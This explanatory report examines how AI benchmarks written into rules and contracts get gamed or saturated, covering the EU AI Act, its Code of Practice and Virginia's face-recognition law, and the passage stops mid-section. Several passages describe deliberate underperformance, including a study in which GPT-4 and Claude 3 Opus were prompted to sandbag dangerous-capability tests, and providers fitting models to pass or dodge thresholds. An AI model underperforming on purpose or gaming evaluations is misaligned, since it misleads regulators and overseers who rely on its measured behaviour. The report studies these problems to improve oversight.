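# Benchmarks named in AI rules and government contracts: how they become fixed targets and how to require testing without that

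## What a benchmark is and how a rule comes to depend on one

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or questions with a scoring method, which developers, buyers and regulators use to compare AI systems. The word comes from land surveying, where a bench mark was a groove in a fixed surface that served as a reference point for measuring heights. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a new model. Many benchmarks measure a skill, such as programming, while safety benchmarks measure harmful behaviour, dangerous capability or resistance to misuse.

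Governments increasingly write testing into laws, codes of practice, technical standards and purchase contracts. An inspector can check a test score more easily than a requirement that an AI system be "safe". Some rules specify one particular benchmark or testing programme, known as a named test. Suppliers then have a reason to fit their products to that test, and it can stay in the rule after it stops measuring what it was chosen to measure.

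### One test, worked through

Suppose a health ministry wants to buy a chatbot for the public and worries that it will help people do harm. The ministry hires a team to write 1,000 harmful requests, each called an item. A grader marks the chatbot's answer to each item as harmful or harmless, and the score is the share of harmful answers. The ministry sets a pass mark of 2 percent, so a product passes if at most 20 of its 1,000 answers are harmful.

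Chance affects the result even when no one tries to game the test, because the 1,000 items are only a sample of what the public might type. A chatbot that would give harmful answers to 2.5 percent of all such requests ought to fail, but on a random draw of 1,000 requests it will still give 20 or fewer harmful answers, and so pass, about 18 percent of the time.

Now suppose the ministry posts the items online so that bidders know what to expect. Developers train language models on web text, and the 1,000 requests may well end up in it. When a model's training data includes test items or close copies of them, this is called contamination. A contaminated chatbot may refuse those 1,000 requests because they were in its training data, but comply with 1,000 new ones. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from programming. In 2023 Arvind Narayanan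 and Sayash Kapoor gave OpenAI's GPT-4 easy problems from Codeforces, a website for coding competitions. The model regularly solved problems added to the site before 5 September 2021 but none of the later ones, which suggests that it had memorised the answers.

Fitting to the test is a broader idea that covers any change that raises a test score without an equal gain in the quality the test stands for. It can happen even if no test items leak. Suppose the ministry keeps its items secret but lets bidders submit as often as they like, and a supplier submits twenty versions of the 2.5 percent chatbot. If their results varied independently, the chance that at least one would pass is about 98 percent. Versions of one product tend to fail on the same items, so the real figure would be lower, but the top score would still be partly luck. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the general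 pattern adaptive overfitting, in which repeated evaluation and tuning leak information about the test into development decisions. A cruder method is to train the model to refuse anything phrased like a test item. The product may then refuse a harmful request in one wording and comply after a minor change, as *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) describes.

Often only part of the improvement in a score comes from fitting the product to the benchmark. A supplier might cut its score from 4 percent to 2 percent while the true rate falls from 4 percent to 3 percent, in which case the product did get safer, but by half as much as the score improved.

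By the third year, say, the five best products give between 2 and 6 harmful answers each, and the rest of the market is close behind. The test is now saturated, meaning that most systems score near the top, so it no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap, calling the result R, and computing exp(−R²). This index approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its standard error. Of 60 widely used text benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which they call high saturation.

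That count depends on a technical choice. To stop very large tests from dominating, the researchers treat a test of *n* items as if it had only √*n*. Under that setting, the ministry's five best products give an index of about 0.94; with all 1,000 items counted, the same scores give about 0.13. When the researchers varied the setting, the ranking of benchmarks by saturation changed little, but roughly four in five benchmarks moved to a different band, mostly a neighbouring one. So there is solid evidence that some benchmarks are much more saturated than others, but the "nearly half" figure is less certain.

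Scores bunched at the top of a valid test may mean that models have mastered the task, as Akhtar and colleagues point out, so saturation is not in itself a fault. But the ministry cannot tell from scores alone whether every product passes its test because suppliers solved the problem or because they fitted their products to the 1,000 items. In the second case, *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) warns, an approved system may carry risks quite different from those its result implies. To tell the two cases apart, the ministry needs other evidence, such as results from a new test that follows the same specification and uses items no supplier has seen.

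### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once the authorities used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its familiar wording in 1997: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies the principle to AI, arguing that a benchmark is valid only while scores on it track the underlying ability. Training on leaked test items, reporting results selectively and tuning a model to its raters' tastes all weaken that link, so the score increasingly measures the effort that went into raising it.

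The link weakens more in some cases than in others. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises mathematical results in which the outcome depends on how common extreme values are in the true quality and in the error, meaning the gap between measure and quality. Where extreme quality is more common than extreme error, optimising for the measure keeps producing real gains. As extreme errors become more common, optimising becomes useless and eventually harmful. For the ministry, the outcome depends on whether an easy trick yields a very low score. If one does, the products with the lowest scores will mostly be those that use it.

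Developers pursue high benchmark scores even when no law requires it. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to score well on one benchmark, ARC-AGI. A rule or contract raises the stakes by tying a sale, a licence or a fine to the result. A supplier just short of the pass mark will spend heavily to reach it, and fitting the product to the test is often the cheapest way. The pressure is greatest on borderline products, where accurate testing matters most, because only a gain that crosses the pass mark is rewarded, while any gain can help on a public ranking. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) gives the example of classifiers that developers tuned to pass a test of equal treatment between groups while the software continued to discriminate through proxies.

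A rule can also give developers a reason to want low scores, for example if a law places extra duties on models that score high for dangerous capability. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. In a 2024 study that Eriksson and colleagues describe, van der Weij and colleagues prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do worse on dangerous-capability tests while maintaining their performance on harmless ones.

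### What reviewers have found wrong, and why regulators still want benchmarks

Eriksson and colleagues work at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, but write in their own name. They collected about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticise AI benchmarks and sorted the criticisms into nine overlapping groups. These include gaming, saturation, poor documentation, narrow coverage (mostly of English text), commercial influence, neglect of social context, trusting a test because others cite it, and the difficulty of testing for dangers nobody has foreseen.

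Weak construct validity, which means that a test does not measure what it claims to, is probably the group that matters most for a rule-writer. In one of the review's examples, a model that appeared to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy had learned to spot the chest drains that doctors insert to treat the condition. When images showing drains were excluded, its performance fell by more than 20 percent. Safety benchmarks can have a similar problem. Ren and colleagues found in 2024 that scores on many of them rise closely with a model's general capability, so a more capable model could reach the pass mark on such a test even if no one had made it safer.

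As its authors acknowledge, the review focused on papers whose main subject was criticism of benchmarks and generally left out papers that introduce or apply them. It therefore catalogues the ways benchmarks fail well, but is a poor guide to how often they do. Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) give better evidence on frequency in *Measuring what matters*. They reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences and judged that very few offer a rigorous evaluation.

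Regulators still want benchmarks, for decent reasons. Officials can compare products from different suppliers because all are scored on the same test. Once its items exist, an automated benchmark runs without human intervention, which costs little compared with paying experts to attack each system by hand. A second laboratory can in principle repeat the test and check the result, which matters when a losing bidder sues. In practice, small changes in prompt formatting can shift scores noticeably, and when Reuel and colleagues examined 24 benchmarks in 2024, they found that only four came with the scripts needed to reproduce results. Eriksson and colleagues conclude that policymakers cannot currently rely on benchmarks alone, or even primarily, for the assurance they want. They call for a standard way of judging which benchmarks to trust rather than for dropping benchmarks altogether.

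### Where a rule can name a test

Four kinds of document can name a test, and they differ in how binding they are. A statute binds everyone within its scope and usually carries penalties. Changing the test is slow because a legislature has to act, unless the statute leaves the detail to an agency.

A technical standard is a specification published by a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Compliance is voluntary, as the US International Trade Administration notes in explaining world trade rules. A standard gains force when a law cites it or a customer insists on it. Some jurisdictions never cite a given standard in law but in effect mandate it through their own business and IT systems, according to *SR Matrix 2023 v2.1 update* (2023) from ISO/IEC JTC 1, the international committee for information technology standards. The document's examples include ISO/IEC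 10646, which defines a universal character set for text.

A procurement specification, the part of a tender that describes what the buyer wants, binds only suppliers who want the sale. A bid that misses its pass mark loses, and a product that falls below the mark after signature may put the supplier in breach of contract. The buyer can rewrite the specification for the next tender without a legislature's approval.

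A code of practice can influence companies even when it is voluntary. The EU's code for general-purpose AI models accompanies the EU AI Act, and the European Commission states that it creates no obligations. But in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission also promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than other ways of proving compliance. Enforcement for signatories focuses on whether they follow the code. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they meet the Act's requirements, and breaches of those requirements have carried fines since 2 August 2026. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show compliance on transparency and copyright through "alternative adequate means". The law firm Mishcon de Reya observed in *The General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) that signing brings no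 presumption of conformity, the legal assumption that whoever follows a document complies with the law behind it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI still signed. If a code like this named a test, the largest suppliers would run it, even though no binding text required them to.

These documents also cite one another. A contract may require compliance with a standard that names a benchmark, and the buyer then depends on a test that the contract never mentions.

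### Degrees of dependence

A rule's wording determines how much it depends on a test. The table gives made-up examples, ordered from the strongest dependence to the weakest, for a fictional test called Harm-1000.

| Dependence | Example wording | What happens when the test stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Named test with a pass mark | "The system shall give at most 2% harmful answers on Harm-1000." | Unsafe products keep passing until someone amends the rule. |
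| Named test without a pass mark | "The supplier shall report its score on Harm-1000." | Suppliers keep reporting the score, but officials can discount it. |
| Official list of accepted tests | "The system shall pass a test on the agency's list." | The agency can strike the test off and leave the rule alone. |
| "Benchmarks" in general | "The supplier shall assess risks with appropriate benchmarks." | The supplier may change tests, but nothing forces it to. |
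| State-of-the-art evaluation | "The supplier shall use state-of-the-art evaluation methods." | The supplier has to move to better methods as they appear. |

The order is approximate. An official list with only one test has the same effect as naming that test, and a long list lets each supplier pick the test that makes its product look best. Without a pass mark, a small difference in score no longer decides whether a product passes, but suppliers still have some incentive to target the test because buyers will compare the reported scores.

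Moving down the table also shifts work onto officials. Anyone can check 20 answers out of 1,000, but to decide whether a benchmark was "appropriate", or an evaluation state of the art, a regulator needs staff who know the field and can defend their view against a supplier's experts. The EU AI Act's phrase "appropriate technical tools and benchmarks", which Bean and colleagues quote, is near this weak end of the table. So is a performance-based requirement, which states the result a supplier must achieve and lets the supplier choose how. Somebody still has to pick a test to verify that result.

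A rule can come to depend on a particular benchmark even if it doesn't name one. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that many benchmarks have become de facto standards through the accumulated choices of the people who use them, though only a small minority of the 3,765 benchmarks in a study cited by Eriksson and colleagues were widely adopted. If a rule calls for "appropriate benchmarks", every supplier may well submit results from the same well-known one. After a few years, officials expect those results and query any file without them, so the rule depends on a single test that no legislator or buyer chose.

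## Finding where current AI rules depend on particular tests

Very few AI rules in force in late 2026 name a benchmark, and neither the EU AI Act nor its code of practice names one for safety. Virginia's law on police use of face recognition names a federal testing programme and sets a pass mark of 98 percent, but that programme measures accuracy rather than harmful behaviour. Most rules let the supplier choose the test and limit that choice only with words such as "appropriate" or "state of the art".

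A search for benchmark names will therefore miss most of the places where rules depend on particular tests. It is more useful to find every point where a test result changes what a supplier has to do. A result may decide whether a supplier can sell a product, or it may add or remove duties. At each point, the reader should work out who picks the test and whether the supplier gains from a high or low score. The standards and official guidance behind a rule need the same check.

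### The AI Act's references to benchmarks

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in education or policing, and for general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models have extra duties because the Act treats these models as having "systemic risk", meaning they could cause harm on a large scale. Both sets of rules mention benchmarks or evaluation.

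| Provision | Content | Degree of dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15(1) | High-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy". | Performance-based, with no test named |
| Article 15(2) | The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks for accuracy and robustness. | None so far, though the results could become accepted tests |
| Article 51(1) | A model has systemic risk if technical tools, including benchmarks, show high-impact capabilities. | "Benchmarks" in general |
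| Annex XIII | The Commission considers benchmarks, among other criteria, when it designates a model itself. | "Benchmarks" in general |
| Article 55(1) | Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them with protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. | State-of-the-art evaluation |

Article 15 will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and nobody yet knows what an "appropriate" level of accuracy is. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) give the example of an app that claims to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8 percent accuracy. If 2 users in 1,000 had melanoma, software that always answered "no melanoma" would be just as accurate and miss every case. The Act requires suppliers to list and justify their metrics but does not specify which metrics, test data or pass mark to use. At the time of writing,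 the researchers found no adopted standard, benchmark, guideline or court ruling that settled the matter, and could not tell whether anyone was developing the benchmarks that Article 15(2) calls for. They worry that suppliers will use superficial tests that compare models with each other but show little about how a system performs in use.

Article 51 depends less on benchmarks in practice than its wording suggests. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), a number that a company can estimate without running any test. But the threshold may soon cover far more models than intended. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code of practice for models with systemic risk, assumed that the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15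 providers. In a statement accompanying the final text, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, and suggested that the Commission consider capability-based thresholds, among other remedies.

Article 51(3) lets the Commission add benchmarks quickly through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. A particular benchmark could therefore become part of EU law without a new statute.

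### A proposal to combine four benchmarks

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) sets out in detail what a capability test under Article 51 might look like. Outside experts wrote it for the Joint Research Centre, and it is not Commission policy.

The paper's worked example uses four public benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, with ten options each. GPQA-diamond has science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour. MATH-level-5 has the hardest problems from a larger mathematics set, and HumanEval has short programming tasks. The paper also recommends small subsets of two benchmarks that test models as agents, SWE-Bench-verified and MLE-Bench, but leaves them out of the calculation.

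They ran 33 models on the four tests and standardized each score by subtracting the test's average and dividing by its spread. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. The first component accounted for 69 percent of the variation, and they treat it as a measure of general capability. To get a model's combined score, they write each test result as a number between 0 and 1, multiply MMLU-Pro by 2.60, GPQA-diamond by 3.27, MATH-level-5 by 2.30 and HumanEval by 1.98, then add the four products and subtract 5.25.

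The threshold comes from a reference model that the regulator considers borderline. For illustration, the authors chose OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 73.5 percent on MMLU-Pro, 43.9 percent on GPQA-diamond, 47.6 percent on MATH-level-5 and 90.2 percent on HumanEval. Its combined score was 0.99. Nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o, reached that score.

The statistics add less than the formula suggests, because the four tests have nearly equal weights, from 0.23 to 0.26, after adjustment for the spread of scores. The authors expect that a plain average would give much the same ranking. They offer a simpler version in which the regulator may set the weights. That version would be easier to defend if a provider disputed its classification.

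Two features of the design would reduce lock-in. Removing any one of the four tests barely changed the ranking of models, with about one pair in 25 swapping places, so the regulator could replace a worn-out test without upsetting the whole classification. Officials can also reset the threshold after a replacement by running the reference model on the new set of tests and using its score, provided that model is still available.

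Even if the overall ranking is stable, a model close to the threshold can cross it when one score changes slightly. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, with a combined score of 1.11, would have dropped below GPT-4o if it had scored 3.5 percentage points lower on GPQA-diamond, which is seven or eight of that test's 198 questions. The scores also contain errors, as the authors acknowledge in calling the exercise a proof of concept. DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, finished third from the bottom because it kept running out of space before it gave an answer. Llama 2 7B, a small and much older model, is listed at 73.3 percent on MATH-level-5, slightly above OpenAI's o1-preview, which is hardly credible. The authors estimated a few missing scores statistically, and this may be one of them.

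### Gaming a test that rewards low scores

DeepSeek-R1's result was an accident, but a provider could produce a similar one on purpose. Classification brings duties, so a provider near the threshold gains from a low score. Hobbhahn and colleagues consider providers that train a model to do badly on the tests or run the tests in a way that hides what the model can do.

Their main safeguard is a detailed procedure that fixes the prompting method, the settings and the number of runs. They would also ban training on the test items to raise or lower a score, and rely on statistical analysis and whistleblowers to catch offenders. If the regulator got substantially better results with the method a provider claimed to have used, the regulator's results would count. They add that a low score damages a provider's reputation with customers. This deterrent is probably weak for older benchmarks, since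 a provider can advertise its results on newer tests instead.

To save costs, the proposal would have providers run the tests in stages, but this makes gaming easier. A model that scored below 65 percent on MMLU-Pro, a figure given only as an illustration, would need no further testing. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 68.4 percent on MMLU-Pro, and its combined score of 1.34 was well above the threshold. With its other scores unchanged, it would have had to lose about 13 percentage points on MMLU-Pro to fall below the combined threshold, but a loss of 3.5 points would have been enough under the staged version. Staging therefore brings back much of the dependence on a single test that the combined score was supposed to avoid.

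### Keeping the four tests up to date

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend a review every six months, with the help of an expert group. Reviewers would replace saturated benchmarks, reset the threshold and revise the instructions for running the tests. Hobbhahn and colleagues also want any policy based on their method to allow better techniques to replace that method.

Their four tests show why the review matters. Around February 2025, the best scores were 81 percent on MMLU-Pro, 72 percent on GPQA-diamond, 95 percent on MATH-level-5 and 97 percent on HumanEval. When the study came out later that year, its authors already considered OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 a more realistic reference model than GPT-4o. In November 2025 Google reported nearly 92 percent on GPQA-diamond for Gemini 3 Pro, so even the test with the most room for improvement in February had little left nine months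 later. If a law had fixed these four tests in early 2025, regulators would have struggled to use them to tell the most advanced models apart by the end of the year.

The proposal's definition of saturation could delay the replacement of a benchmark. It counts a benchmark as saturated when the three best models score within one percentage point of the maximum. HumanEval does not meet that condition in the study's data, where the top three scores are 97.0, 95.1 and 93.9 percent, but the authors think it plausible that the test no longer distinguishes between leading models. Wrong answer keys can make a perfect score impossible, so the authors would let the regulator lower the maximum. Whether a test is replaced would then depend on an official's judgement, which a provider that benefits from the old test could challenge.

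The selection criteria involve another compromise. For providers to test their own models, the test items have to be public, which makes it more likely that models will be trained on them. The paper suggests that the regulator could keep hidden test sets or let providers access private benchmarks through an online interface.

### Adding safety benchmarks

A capability score does not show how likely a model is to do harm. Vanschoren (2025) points out that a model below the frontier might still help someone carry out a cyberattack, and therefore proposes classifying models by a combination of general capability and harmful tendencies, with safety benchmarks used to measure those tendencies. The paper, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, is a companion study for the Joint Research Centre and is likewise not Commission policy.

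Safety testing is expensive, so the proposal has two tiers. The first would give every general-purpose model cheap capability tests, plus efficient tests for harmful manipulation and for loss of control (when people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model). A model that stayed below the capability threshold and showed no warning signs on the other tests would generally need no more testing. The second tier would apply more rigorous tests for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons, to models above the threshold and to any model intended for a sensitive field such as medical diagnosis.

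The scheme is weakest in its first tier, which would release most models from further scrutiny. By Vanschoren's own account, cybersecurity tests are fairly mature, but tests for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. The first tier would therefore rely on some of the least developed tests, and if they missed a risk, the model would not go on to the better tests in the second tier.

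Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 safety datasets, but many cover one narrow topic, and many contain items written by language models, which can be unreliable. Some tests are broader, such as AILuminate from the industry consortium MLCommons, which uses both public and private prompts and covers 12 types of hazard, though not every harm. Vanschoren concludes that the six-monthly updates proposed for capability tests should probably extend to safety benchmarks, and that human experts should keep attacking models by hand to find faults that fixed tests miss.

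### What the Code of Practice requires

Once a model counts as having systemic risk, its provider can follow the code's safety and security chapter to meet its duties. The chapter requires evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art" but names no test. It lists benchmarks as one example of a method, alongside simulations, attacks by human testers and studies of how much a model helps people with a task. This is the weakest degree of dependence described in the previous section.

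Appendix 3 sets out how to evaluate models. Tests must be reproducible and have both internal validity (they measure accurately in the test setting) and external validity (the results carry over to the real world). Companies must use state-of-the-art elicitation, which means drawing out a model's capabilities, for example by giving it tools or more computing time. They must put at least as much effort into this as the criminals or other misusers they are worried about would, and must reduce the risk that a model deliberately underperforms.

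Several other provisions make it harder to comply through a good benchmark score alone. Every evaluation programme has to include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Companies report all relevant results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, and describe the tasks, the scoring and the elicitation. They attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Such samples would make it easier to spot a score that came from blanket refusals or from answers the grader misread.

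The chapter also deals with tests that go out of date. A company must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that new developments have materially undermined its justification for releasing the model. The listed examples include developments that damage the external validity of its evaluations and material improvements in evaluation methods. Evidence that a model had trained on the test items would presumably qualify. With some exceptions, the company must in any case send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months.

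As with other loosely worded rules, officials have to do much of the work. The drafting chairs urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.

### The exemption for "similarly safe" models

Test scores have their most direct effect in Appendix 2 of the chapter, which lets a company treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an older one, called a safe reference model. The older model must have been on the market before the code came out in July 2025 or have gone through the full risk assessment. The company must also know this model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

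To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on "light-weight benchmarks" of general capability and of capability related to the risk. The company compares the models separately for each risk. If the new model qualifies for a risk, the company does not have to use independent external evaluators to test for that risk before release, or give outside evaluators free access afterwards to study it. If the model qualifies for every risk the company has identified, the company can also stop the six-monthly updates.

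The exemption makes sense because evaluators are scarce, and a slightly smaller version of a model that experts have already examined may not need the same examination. But the exemption rewards scores that are no higher than before, and the company chooses the benchmarks.

A company could exploit this comparison without any tampering, because defects that would make a benchmark useless to a buyer can help a new model pass. Suppose the reference model scores 97 percent on a saturated benchmark and a much more capable successor also scores 97 percent. The successor passes because the test can't measure the improvement. A test that is too hard for both models has the same flaw, since both score close to zero. Contamination can also help the company. If leaked test items inflated the reference model's score, a more capable new model could still score below it.

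The remaining conditions prevent much of this. The benchmarks must be at least state of the art, which should exclude an obviously saturated one, and the company must run them under the chapter's general rules on evaluation. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on any of them, although the company may disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. The company must not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm. There must be no known difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has risen. The company must also leave a safety margin for measurement error and justify its claim to the AI Office. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the work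 it skipped.

Most of these conditions depend on what the company knows or can reasonably foresee, which depends on how hard it looks. The exemption removes the external evaluators, who might find a dangerous difference that the company missed. An official who reviews such a claim should therefore start with the choice of benchmarks. If both models score close to 0 or 100 percent, the scores are weak evidence of whether the two are equally safe. The official can also ask for results on a new equivalent test, or on a harder one where the reference model scores near the middle of the range.

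### What the popular benchmarks would cover

If companies can choose their benchmarks, many will start with the ones they already publish. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined how well such benchmarks match the risks in the code. They read the public documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google and selected five benchmarks these companies commonly report: MMLU, BBQ, Big Bench Hard, CommonsenseQA and TruthfulQA. They added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer test of expert knowledge. The six contain 194,955 questions by their count.

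The researchers labelled 597 questions by hand according to the 13 capabilities and 9 tendencies in their version of the code's list. They tested three language models against these labels and chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose labels matched theirs best. Its Cohen's kappa was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They then used the model to label the whole collection.

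Most of the questions concerned hallucination (a model's tendency to present false information as fact), social bias or general reliability. To estimate coverage of the code's four main risks, the researchers decided which capabilities and tendencies contribute to each risk and added up the matching questions. The table shows their coverage figures alongside the number of questions that address the dangerous capability itself.

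| Risk | Reported coverage | Questions on the capability itself |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 88.2% | 642 on manipulation, persuasion or deception |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 1.7% | 17 |
| Cyber offence | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber capability |
| Loss of control | 0.4% | 5 on autonomy, and none on evading oversight, self-replication or AI research |

The 88.2 percent figure is misleading because it comes almost entirely from questions on hallucination and bias, which the researchers counted as components of manipulation. Only about 0.3 percent of the questions test manipulation directly. A question can also carry several labels, so the percentages count some questions more than once.

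Other figures also need caution. The study counts 115,700 questions in MMLU, but the benchmark's test set has only 14,042. The larger number matches the full download, which includes almost 100,000 auxiliary training questions on which developers don't report scores. The labelling model also marked 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, which is implausible for an academic exam. Those questions make up more than half of the reported coverage for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The check against human labels is weak evidence of accuracy on rare categories, because a sample of 597 questions would contain hardly any questions from them.

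The main finding is probably still correct despite these problems. The six benchmarks consist largely of exam questions, puzzles and bias tests, so they can't be expected to show whether a model can evade human oversight. But the finding applies only to these six. Prandi and colleagues left out SecureBio, a biology test that their own survey lists for both OpenAI and Anthropic, and they acknowledge that companies also commission confidential evaluations from specialists. Officials should treat the study as a warning about reports that rely on popular benchmarks, not as evidence that no better tests exist.

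### How standards and enforcement could bring in a test

A particular test could also enter EU rules through harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal has published the reference to a standard, companies that follow it are presumed to conform to the legal requirements it covers. A benchmark named in such a standard would therefore become close to compulsory.

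According to the European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines for harmonised standards in April and August 2025. They published one in October 2026, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Partly because of the delay, legislators postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Commission has not requested any standards for general-purpose models.

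prEN 18229-2, on accuracy and robustness, is the draft to watch. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to cover how to select, measure and document accuracy metrics, but not to set an acceptable level. If they are right, it will be a management-based requirement, meaning suppliers must run and document a process. Reports on computer vision and language tasks are also in preparation. Readers should check the final versions for named datasets, including in annexes and examples, because suppliers often copy an example when the main text leaves them a choice.

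Guidance could have a similar effect sooner. Companies that sign the code agree to interpret its safety chapter in line with any guidance the AI Office issues on the Act. If that guidance listed suitable benchmarks, the code would move from "state-of-the-art evaluation" towards an official list of accepted tests, without any change to its wording.

Enforcement can create dependence on a particular test in the same informal way. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself and restrict their access to the market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.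 When the office evaluates a model, it must choose a test, and other companies will want to know which one. If it uses the same test several times, providers will start to prepare for it. The office can limit this by varying its tests and stating that no single result will settle a case.

### The United States and China

US federal purchasing rules also leave the choice of test open. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which directs how federal agencies carry out the president's policies, issued memorandum M-26-04 on "unbiased AI". It sets the principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality for the large language models that agencies buy. Agencies are to ask suppliers for documents such as a model card, a developer's summary of how it built and tested a model. Model cards usually include benchmark scores, but the developer decides which ones to report. In March 2026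 the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of other agencies, proposed an AI contract clause that repeats the two principles.

An agency that wants to check a chatbot against a principle such as ideological neutrality before buying it has to find a test, because the principle does not include one. The test may be named only in the tender documents or in an evaluator's instructions, so anyone checking whether US purchasing depends on particular tests has to read individual tenders as well as the memorandum.

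China's standard for generative AI services takes a different approach and has suppliers build and refresh their own bank of test questions.

Governments have also begun to produce their own benchmarks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology helped build DualChem, which has 600 questions and results for about 30 models. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology began a safety benchmark in July 2026. A government benchmark places no duty on suppliers until a law, standard or contract relies on it, but its official origin makes it an easy choice for a rule-writer who needs a test and lacks the expertise to compare the alternatives. A search of new standards and tenders should therefore include both benchmarks by name.

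## Why a named test is hard to replace

A test's name can stay in a rule long after the test has changed. In 2022, for example, Virginia's law on police use of face recognition tied approval of the software to a federal testing programme. The law expired on 1 July 2026.

### Virginia's 98 percent rule

In 2021 Virginia barred local and campus police from buying or using face recognition unless a statute expressly allowed it, according to the Virginia Public Access Project's *Facial recognition technology; authorization of use by local law-enforcement agencies* (2021). The Security Industry Association, a trade body, reports in *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022) that legislators worried the ban was hampering criminal investigations. In April 2022 they replaced the ban with a law that allowed 14 uses, such as helping to identify a suspect or a missing person.

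The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses*, the section on the State Police, required the state's purchasing office to approve each facial recognition product, and allowed it to approve only those that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had evaluated in its Face Recognition Vendor Test. The algorithm also needed a true positive rate of at least 98 percent on "one or more datasets relevant to the application", and "minimal performance variations" by race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender. Suppliers had to provide NIST results every year to show that they still complied.

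A true positive is a correct match between two photos of the same person. The law set no limit on false matches, in which the software links photos of different people. A program that declared every pair of photos a match would score 100 percent true positives. Real products give each pair a similarity score and report a match above some threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more true matches but also produces more false ones, so 98 percent true positives means little without a specified false-match rate. If a product wrongly matches 1 in 100,000 pairs of different people, a search through a million photos, treated as a million separate comparisons, would turn up about ten wrong people. At 1 in a million, it would turn up about one.

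The law also didn't specify which dataset was "relevant", and one was enough. Mugshots are relevant to police work, but an investigator may start with a blurred picture from a security camera. Patrick Grother of NIST explains in *Face Recognition* (2026) that the technology works within a "capture envelope" of acceptable conditions, such as pose, lighting and resolution. Outside that envelope, software can miss more true matches and make more false ones. A high score on mugshots is therefore weak evidence of how a product will handle a poor image.

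The law also did not define "minimal" variation or specify which errors to compare. Grother shows results for one algorithm, Innovatrics version 011, with the same threshold for everyone. Among men aged 20 to 35, it wrongly matched about 1 in 24,000 pairs of men born in Poland and about 1 in 1,550 pairs born in Ghana, a fifteenfold difference. The only measure the law mentioned was true positives, and an official who compared only those between groups would not see this difference.

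### How the purchasing office filled the gaps

The purchasing office supplied some of the missing detail in the Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025), sent to police chiefs and sheriffs on 30 June. Every approved algorithm had reached 98 percent on at least five datasets in NIST's one-to-one test or at least three in its one-to-many test. A one-to-one test checks whether two photos show the same person, as a passport gate does. A one-to-many test searches a database for a face, which is closer to what an investigator does with a photo of an unknown suspect, but the office accepted one-to-one results on their own.

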